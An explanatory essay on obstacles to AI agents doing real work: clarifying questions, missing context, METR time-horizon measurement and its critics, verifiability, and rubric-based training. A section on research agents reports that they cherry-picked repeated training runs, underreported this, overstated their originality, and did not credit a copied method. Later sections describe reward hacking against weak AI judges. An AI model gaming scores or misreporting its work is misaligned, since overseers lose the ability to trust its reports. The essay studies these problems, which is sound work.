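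Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of the runs that involved finding information, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model exceeded 5%. Across all tasks, only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said. Agents can fail far more often when they don't ask for missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that agents passed 75% to 89% of tasks with complete information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing.

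Agents sometimes guess correctly, which can hide their failure to resolve an ambiguous request. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes tasks in which an agent must find an item on a website from an ambiguous request. In 112 runs, four models chose the correct item 78 times, but in 69 of those cases the request still had at least two possible readings when they chose. Only three of the correct choices followed an answer from the user. Guessing can work on a short task, but if a longer job requires five independent guesses and the agent has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will get all five right only about a third of the time.

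When agents do ask, they recover a good part of the loss. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required agents to question the simulated user. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, the older Claude models up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 54%. The share of the loss recovered is smaller than these figures. For example, a model that fell from 50% to 30% without the details and rose to 40% by asking would be at 80% of its full performance, but would have recovered only half of what it lost. The simulated user was also more helpful than real users usually are, since it answered every time and could tell the agent which files to change.

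*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would do little to stop agents breaking constraints. On PersonaCUABench tasks that involved finding information, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when the user had made the original request in full.

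Training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained for this purpose, which asked a question on 85.6% of underspecified instructions. Across complete and underspecified instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. HiL-Bench reports that training a fairly small model to ask better questions also helped it finish more tasks, including in fields outside its training. The reluctance to ask therefore comes partly from how developers have trained these models, and it could shrink quickly.

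Every question an agent asks takes up somebody's time, and someone with twenty agents could easily spend the day answering questions that one experienced assistant would have settled alone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who runs several agents at once and is only occasionally available. While waiting for an answer, an agent can do work that doesn't depend on it or search existing records for the missing detail, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first.

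Inferring the client's intentions would save that time, but it works only if earlier information points to the answer. Feng and colleagues examined 147 groups of requirements that users introduced after the first stage of a task. Agents could have anticipated the general direction of 42, but could have built only 16 early with little risk of getting the details wrong. Another 85 depended on something the user had not yet said or nobody had yet discovered.

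## Self-containment: missing context and messy surroundings

A job can be clearly specified without being self-contained, because its description may leave out things the worker needs. "Move the customer database to the new server by Friday without losing any records" leaves little doubt about the result. But whoever does it needs passwords, permission to shut down the old server, and perhaps the knowledge that last year's attempt failed because the accounts department runs its reports on Thursday nights.

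Context is the knowledge of a project, organisation or client that a worker has and a task description leaves out. Some of it is history that somebody could write down, such as why a team rejected an obvious design. Some is tacit. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", giving the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't explain. An experienced editor may likewise sense that a paragraph will annoy a client without being able to state a rule.

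Work also has surroundings that can interfere with it. Colleagues have their own plans, tools break, a budget can run out, and some mistakes can't be undone. Benchmark developers usually leave all of these out of their tasks.

Email is an everyday example of work that can depend on context a model doesn't have. In 2025 Epoch AI asked why people still wrote their own emails when models could do some hour-long programming tasks. Models could already write plausible emails quickly, so one of its researchers looked at emails from the previous year and listed what else an AI would have needed to handle them. For one about a possible job, it needed to know whether the recipient was interested and free to talk, and for another, what two people had said in an earlier conversation.

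### Measuring a time horizon

Much of the evidence on self-containment comes from METR's work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that took people from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task was to identify which of four files was a shell script, and an eight-hour task was to make a program for testing financial trades run far faster.

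The researchers first timed skilled professionals over more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If one person needed 30 minutes and another 120, the length would be √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 75. For the 21 tasks without usable timings, they relied on estimates.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*:

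*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

The fit chooses *h* and β to match the model's results as closely as possible. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, going from ten minutes to twenty counts as much as going from five hours to ten.

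OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes at 50% success. Horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter, which on a logistic curve would mean that a model like o3 completed 80% of 22-minute tasks but only a little over a third of 220-minute tasks. Success also varied widely among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks of roughly that length, it completed about a third every time, another third never, and the rest sometimes.

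A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish several times faster. METR wants the parts of a long task to depend on one another, so a thousand separate one-hour problems would not count as a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complex system fits this description when each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only in light of earlier attempts.

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest time horizon of any model grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. But the figures depend heavily on the kind of work. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, which METR attributes partly to the models' poor perception. In 2025, models failed more often at some two-minute office tasks than at programming tasks that take people an hour. Epoch AI reported that year that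 on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, people took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best AI system succeeded a little over 40% of the time.

### Two hours for a newcomer

METR's human testers were skilled but new to each task. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from one of METR's own code repositories and split one in two, making six jobs. They compared how long the jobs took the repository's maintainers, who knew the code, with how long they took outside contractors. Contractor times are available for four of the six jobs.

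| Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Maintainers' verdict on the contractor's work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | Ready to merge |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | Needed changes before merging |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | Ready to merge (a slightly different version of the job) |
| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | Could be merged, with small faults |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and often didn't know the tools and techniques that the project used. The AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. One job, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, consisted of writing simple comments in ten files. Based on the maintainer's time alone, one would have expected the models to succeed, but none of the three completed it in about thirty attempts. Across the six jobs,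 the models did roughly as well as the contractors' times predicted and worse than the maintainers' times predicted.

METR therefore advises people to read a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new employee or a freelancer two hours. If the contractors' ratio applied generally, an insider would need about 7 to 24 minutes for a newcomer's two-hour job. But four timings from one repository are too few for a reliable conversion. The gap should also be smaller on METR's benchmark tasks, which were designed to need little context. It will probably be largest on work like the maintainers' own, where somebody already knows the answers to most of a newcomer's questions.

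### Sixteen kinds of messiness

Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 features they thought made real work harder.

| Feature | A task has it if … |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | it comes from or represents a real job that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | success depends on rationing something irreplaceable, such as a fixed number of queries |
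| Hard to reset | the agent can't easily return to the starting point |
| Irreversible mistakes | a weaker professional could well do permanent damage in the first half of the work |
| Changing environment | things change even when the agent does nothing |
| Unclear causes | the agent can't easily tell its own effects from other events |
| Not purely automatic scoring | a program can't do all the marking |
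| Implicit purpose | work could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the marking checks for this |
| Unclear scoring | the agent lacks information about the marking that would affect its choices |
| Opponents | other agents or programs exploit its weaknesses |
| No means of checking | the agent has no ready way to test its answer |
| Real-time coordination | the agent must keep pace with others or run several live processes at once |
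| Self-modification | the agent must alter its own code or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | the agent must make itself permanently better at many tasks |
| Information seeking | the agent must discover facts it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | an unusual constraint causes much of the difficulty |

The cause of a result can be unclear. For example, an agent might be trying to speed up a computer network that sometimes slows down by itself. If the network slows after the agent makes a change, the agent can't be sure that the change was responsible.

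Messiness covers more than a lack of self-containment, since several of its features concern vague goals or results that are hard to check. Prior knowledge of the project, which made a big difference to the contractors, isn't one of the features, although information seeking comes close. A messiness score therefore can't show how much harm missing context alone does.

The average task scored only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness. For each additional point, models' success rates were about 8.1% lower than task length predicted. The researchers warn that this figure may exaggerate the effect, because they chose the features partly by what they expected current models to struggle with. When they split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, performance improved at a similar rate in both, and they saw no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

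If that pattern held for real work, messiness would delay AI's progress rather than stop it. If horizons on messy work were ten times shorter but doubled every seven months, as on clean work, they would lag by about 3.3 doublings, or just under two years. But the average score was only 3.2, so even the messier half of METR's tasks was fairly tidy, and the result is weak evidence about work with ten or twelve of these features.

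Making a task messier doesn't always make it harder for AI. In one experiment, researchers modified a task that required finding a fact in a set of documents by giving the files and folders meaningless names and removing the name of the relevant report from the question. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the phrase "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. This was only one task, but it shows that a person's sense of what makes work difficult may not apply to a model.

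### The argument over the headline

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published by the AI news site Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's main result should have been how models did on the messier tasks. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of them, and METR itself had described messiness as one way its tasks differ from hard real-world ones. Witkin adds that the graph would have had much less influence if METR had publicised that figure instead.

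Witkin is right that the original headline encouraged people to assume too much about ordinary jobs, but the 30% figure would have been a poor substitute. Messier tasks tended to take people longer, so part of the low success rate came from their length. The figure also applied to models available in early 2025, whereas METR was mainly trying to measure change over several years.

His criticism of the human timings is harder to answer. He estimates that METR had about three timings per task, from engineers recruited largely through its employees' contacts and paid by the hour, with bonuses for speed. He also argues that specialists might do the long tasks much faster than METR's testers but save little time on the short ones. In that case, correcting the timings would reduce them most for the long tasks and make AI's progress look slower.

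METR did not comment to Transformer before publication, but in January 2026 one of the time-horizon paper's main authors published a list of its limits in response to critics in general. He said the trend's slope mattered more than any one model's horizon, and that the error bars were real. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. He also said that all the tasks were self-contained and none involved a continuing exchange with a person, whereas most human projects lasting months require collaboration. It's therefore unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

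A later reanalysis supports METR on the trend and Witkin on the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Including people's failed attempts, which METR had left out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks, but this remains untested because METR has not published the necessary data.

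### The measure in late 2026

By early 2026 few of METR's tasks were still too hard for the best models. A model's time horizon is easy to estimate when it completes most of the short tasks and few of the long ones. If it also completes many of the longest, it is hard to tell at what task length its success rate falls to half. In January METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR's announcement of the new task set, 2026), but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes that set as nearly saturated.

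Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the lengths of the longest tasks were more often guesses than measurements. Cotra, who works at METR, had recently predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she already considered that much too low. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

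Equal steps on the graph may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method fits the data better than METR's and still shows exponential growth overall.

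In November, METR published results on new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites figures from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

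Figures from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons on actual work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If so, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is probably a few hours rather than a week. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding on 79% of checks on training runs but failing on 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

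Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. He used models' scores on Epoch AI's general capability index to estimate their horizons on METR's tasks, and compared these with company data for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's graph predicted. This is evidence against the idea that messy work follows the same trend a little later, but it covers only a few months.

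One weakness of the comparison is that Naam converted one measure into another instead of testing models on both kinds of work. He also acknowledges objections about his choice of index and about workplace tasks that may be impossible. Context could also account for part of the gap. If the companies measure a task by the time their own staff would need, METR's contractor experiment suggests that a newcomer would need 5 to 18 times as long. Adjusting for this would reduce OpenAI's factor of 33 to roughly two to six.

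### Supplying the context

If missing context is a large part of the problem, employers could try to provide it, most simply by putting more material into the model's input. Even in 2025, the amount of text was not always the limit. Epoch AI noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1% on a test of keeping track of very long artificial conversations. But a long input can also hurt performance. For example, agents whose work had been interrupted by a change did better after researchers deleted the old conversation.

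Access to company systems helps when the missing facts are in a calendar, a code repository or a customer database. Epoch AI considered calendar access an easy problem and capturing in-person conversations a much harder one. A company would have to record conversations routinely, protect the recordings, and persuade people to accept being recorded. An assistant would also have to learn which opportunities its user cares about and how that user likes to write, and people seldom record such preferences.

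Agents also have to look for the information available to them. In the 2025 paper's transcripts, models that had been told where to find a tool's instructions usually guessed how it worked and opened the file only after an error. Agents have become much better at using tools than those older models, but the newer agents that seldom ask about missing requirements have a similar weakness. Access to a knowledgeable colleague helps them little if they don't consult that person.

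Splitting a job into short, self-contained pieces avoids some of the problem but creates more work for whoever splits it. Epoch AI points out that an AI able to do every one-second task would not necessarily be able to run the economy. Somebody would still have to work out which pieces were needed, pass findings from one piece to another, and trace a bad result to the step that caused it.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the missing ability is learning on the job. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he describes spending many hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for instance by tidying transcripts and choosing clips. Their first attempts were passable, but they didn't improve with practice as a human editor would. He could change their instructions, but he argues this is a poor replacement for experience. He compares it to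 teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about what went wrong.

His argument is strongest for tacit knowledge, which by definition is hard to write down. It's weaker for software, where the code, the tests and the record of past changes already contain much of what a newcomer needs. The contractor timings show how valuable retained knowledge could be. If the contractor who took 81 minutes over a five-minute repair spent all the extra time learning things useful for every later repair, that repair and nine like it would take 126 minutes in total. Ten contractors who each started from nothing would need 810 minutes. Real learning is never so complete, but an agent that forgets everything between jobs starts from nothing each time, as those ten contractors would.

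Kwa and colleagues suggested that longer horizons might eventually solve this problem. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could handle a month-long task might learn an organisation's context as a person does. They defined a month as 167 working hours and expected AI to reach that horizon on software tasks between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A 40-hour horizon in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

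An agent must remember and use what it learns during a long task, so growing horizons are some evidence of progress on Patel's problem. But METR starts every run afresh, and its tasks have not tested whether experience from one job improves the next. The tasks used for the original trend also leave out conversation with colleagues, from which new employees learn a great deal. OpenAI describes its own progress in similarly limited terms. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

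## Verifiability: answer keys, automatic graders and human judgement

Even with a clear request and all the context, a worker may be unable to tell whether the finished work is good. A bookkeeper can recheck a payroll in an afternoon, but a shop owner who raises prices may have to wait a year to learn whether that was wise. Even then, a new competitor might explain a fall in sales.

How verifiable a task is depends on how quickly and cheaply someone can check a result, how reliably the check separates good results from bad ones, and how closely competent judges agree. A task may meet only some of these criteria. The hidden tests in SWE-bench run quickly and cheaply, but some of them reject correct repairs. Three editors can each read an article in ten minutes and still disagree about its quality.

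Checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, as with a sudoku, about equally hard, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, or much harder. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a moment, but testing it takes years. He adds that preparation can make checking easier. Reading a stranger's program for errors is tedious, but a computer can do most of the checking with a good set of test cases.

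Anyone can check a completed sudoku from the rules alone, but a quick check of a competition answer requires an answer key, which somebody has to prepare by solving the problem first. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability* (2025), draws this distinction between problems that come with their own check and problems that people can check only with privileged information. Answer keys are very useful for testing and training AI, but much less useful to employers, who seldom pay for an answer they already have.

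### Practising against an automatic check

The same checks that make a task convenient for testing also allow AI developers to train on it. The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and one round of it works as follows:

1. The model attempts a problem several times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches and 0 otherwise.
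3. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce the attempts that scored above average, and less likely to produce the others.

The developer repeats this over thousands of problems. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. In a common version of the method, those differences determine how strongly each attempt counts. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Trainers therefore want problems that a model solves only some of the time, and benchmark developers look for problems of similar difficulty.

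Models trained this way don't need to be shown how to solve problems. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote in December 2025 that they learn on their own to break a problem into intermediate steps (quoted in Willison, 2025). He credited most of that year's progress in AI to longer training of this kind.

A task needs more than instructions to be usable for such practice. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes training agents to operate a computer through its screen, requires a fixed starting state, a finished state that the task's creator can reach, and a program that returns 0 for the start and 1 for the finish. SWE-bench applied nearly the same rule by keeping only repairs whose tests failed on the old code and passed on the new. The same procedure can therefore turn old repairs into test questions or training material. *UI-Mate* points out that a checker can satisfy this rule and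 still misjudge whether the instructions were followed.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Tasks are most trainable when everyone accepts the correct answer, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check closely matches real quality, and solutions can be ranked instead of only passed or failed. Wei observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years had all these properties except the last.

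He cites AI's having solved most of those benchmarks as evidence for the law. AI's later proofs of famous conjectures also fit the law, because a computer can check a formal proof. But benchmark history can't show that hard-to-verify tasks are harder to train for, because few popular benchmarks have tested such tasks.

Karpathy made a similar argument in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability*, which Hsu (2025) excerpts. To "practice" a task well, he argued, an AI system must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and get an automatic reward for each. Otherwise, progress depends on weaker methods such as imitating people, or on skills carrying over from other tasks. In the full text, reposted by MarketNews, he says this is why AI has progressed quickly on mathematics, code and puzzles with correct answers, but more slowly on creative and strategic work that combines context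 with common sense.

By December Karpathy had largely lost trust in benchmarks because they are verifiable almost by definition, which lets developers train on very similar tasks. A test designer who was a main contributor to METR's time-horizon research made the same point. He said that any task a program can grade could also be used for training, and that AI companies train heavily on such tasks. He said it would be hard for METR to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the companies' own, which it would need to do to avoid overstating real-world ability at all.

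The invented company's test overstated AI's usefulness because AI did better on gradable tasks than on other tasks. Training on gradable tasks will widen that difference unless the skills carry over to the other tasks.

### Code that passes the tests

METR has twice measured the difference between passing a program's tests and satisfying a qualified reviewer. Its *Research Update*, from August 2025, gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from one and three from the other. The issues had taken the projects' own maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, averaging 1.3 hours. METR then ran tests, hidden from the agent, that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR also read the issues to confirm that they needed no private knowledge, and excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online.

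The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions, four that had passed and 11 that had failed, to see whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without substantial extra work. They judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Problem found in review | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed the tests (4) |
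|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or substandard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or data-type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor-quality code | 64% | 50% |

Only four submissions passed, so each one accounts for 25 percentage points. Still, passing the tests seems to reveal little beyond whether the main function works. All 15 submissions had at least three of the five problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original jobs took. The agent's work had some value, but an employer who relied on the test results would have badly underestimated how much work remained.

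A stricter automatic grader could have caught many of these faults, since programmers routinely use software to check formatting and data types and to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. It is harder to automate checks of whether the documentation is clear or whether the next programmer will find the code easy to change.

The two projects also have unusually high standards, because hundreds of people contribute to them. The researchers used a basic agent and chose issues that came with good tests, which may have made the requests clearer than usual. They judged the submissions themselves and describe their repair times as very rough.

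In March 2026 METR published a larger study with actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI submissions to 95 tasks. The submissions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR asked them to judge the submissions as they normally would, but to ignore missing tests.

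Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68%. METR used this figure as the standard for a good submission. If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

The automatic score needs no adjustment, because all the human repairs pass the tests. The models' adjusted scores with maintainers averaged about 24 percentage points below their automatic scores, so a model with an adjusted score of 50% would typically have passed the tests on about 74% of tasks. The average gap was 35 points without the adjustment, so inconsistent reviewing explains some, but not most, of it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the submissions that passed the tests.

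Their reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to fix the original problem. Even when METR counted any submission that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, scores were still about half the automatic ones. METR also had maintainers review 31 submissions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid solution. That sample is too small to contradict OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks its model had trouble with had unfair tests.

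The models had one attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewers, while human programmers usually revise their work several times. METR therefore doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked on old versions of their projects, without their usual automatic checks, and may have recognised some of the repairs written by humans.

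The evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. It improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, so developers had evidently found a way to improve qualities the tests don't measure.

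### What agents report about their own research

Reviewers matter more when the agent also writes the account of its own results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", presents early results from Epoch AI's InnovationEval evaluation.

Two agents, one running Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for this and excluded improvements outside the task's scope,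 the figure was 15%.

Both agents reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance, so this can make a useless method look good. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both also described their methods as more original than they were.

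Newer models that had probably seen the human invention during training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial copy of the invention, but did not mention the method's source.

The agents had a numerical score to improve, but nobody checked their methods, or their description of those methods, until afterwards. The study therefore also shows how an automatic measure can mislead when agents have a lot of freedom in how they improve it. It tested a single invention with very few runs, so it can't show how often agents write misleading reports.

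Agents behaved better in a much larger project this autumn. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work. Every result could be checked by running code, and a shared record linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, making 32 corrections. The tasks and instructions differed from Epoch AI's, so this doesn't prove that the checks caused the corrections. The agents also had few new ideas, and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

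Checking AI's work can use up the time that the AI saves. Suppose a job takes a person *T* minutes, AI does it correctly with probability *p*, and a reliable check takes *c* minutes. A person who checks every result and redoes the failures spends an average of *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* minutes per job. That is less than *T* only if

*c* < *pT*.

For an hour-long job that AI gets right half the time, the check must therefore take less than 30 minutes. A program's test suite easily meets this limit, but a careful review of a research project may not. If nobody can check the result reliably, the mistakes remain in the work. The METR researcher who described the problem of realistic tests also wrote that some jobs of this kind, where errors have serious consequences, require a success rate of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile.

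### Rubrics and AI judges

When a task has no perfect automatic check, AI developers can write a rubric, a list of separate requirements, and have another AI model mark each response against it. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the likely cause and 3 for explaining when to seek urgent help, with a 2-point penalty for recommending an unnecessary drug. The score is usually the total weight of the good features a response has and the faults it avoids, divided by the total of all the weights. A response that names the cause, omits the advice on urgent help and recommends no drug scores (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7.

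A model can then train on these scores as it would on mathematics answers. METR wrote in its 2025 study that if AI judges can provide useful rewards for such work, the gap between test results and human review is less likely to be a fundamental barrier.

How well this works depends heavily on the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. A panel of three even stronger models from different companies then marked the same responses. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical requirements and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

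With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Among the requirements for which the model newly gained credit at each stage, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge often gave credit when a response met only part of a requirement, merely implied it, or discussed a related subject. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved at first and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong judge, it kept improving on that benchmark, and the share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% without rising.

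*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents the problem with a simple equation:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random error.

A model's score can rise during training because its work improves or because it exploits the judge's biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by having a stronger judge score the same responses throughout training. It is no cause for alarm if the original judge always scores two points higher than the stronger one, but if the gap keeps growing, the model is probably learning to exploit the original judge's biases.

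A good judge can't make up for a bad rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a judge using a rubric preferred the trained model's response to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things a response should contain, such as a particular fact about blood plasma in pregnancy, so the model learned to write longer responses packed with claims. These were more complete but less concise and less accurate. Gaps in a rubric can be more likely to go unnoticed when AI writes it. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of AI-written rubrics that left out something essential and gave full marks to poor responses.

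Other researchers are trying to do without rubrics. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that recognises expert writing. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks, such as writing a summary, into a game. The system secretly makes one participant a spy. All the participants do the task, then vote on who the spy is. Because the system chose the spy, a program can check the votes and reward correct ones. Participants who attract little suspicion also earn a reward. The check is exact, but it measures success at the game, and whether the summaries improve depends on how closely the skills needed to win match those needed to write a good summary.

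These results support a limited version of METR's hope. With strong judges, developers can train models on work that no program can grade, but they have to keep comparing the judges' scores with some independent judgement. Even Mahmoud and colleagues' panel consisted of AI models, which agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

### Does practice on checkable tasks carry over?

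If skill at mathematics and programming spread to everything else, it would matter less that developers train on convenient tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by varying the training questions and the source of the reward separately. They trained a small model that had not already been trained as an assistant on 5,000 questions. In some versions the reward came from an answer checker, and in others it came from a reward model, which is an AI model that has learned from human preferences to score whole responses.

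The table gives scores in percent for mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and two tests of open-ended conversation. In the conversation tests, an AI judge compares the model's responses with those of another model.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics questions, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
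| Mathematics questions, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics with checker, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on checkable mathematics also improved conversation, producing 45% of the gain from chat training on one conversation test and 71% on the other. Adding more checkable questions may not close the remaining gap with chat training. Other researchers trained a model of the same size on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, and it scored only 30.3% and 65.0% on the two tests.

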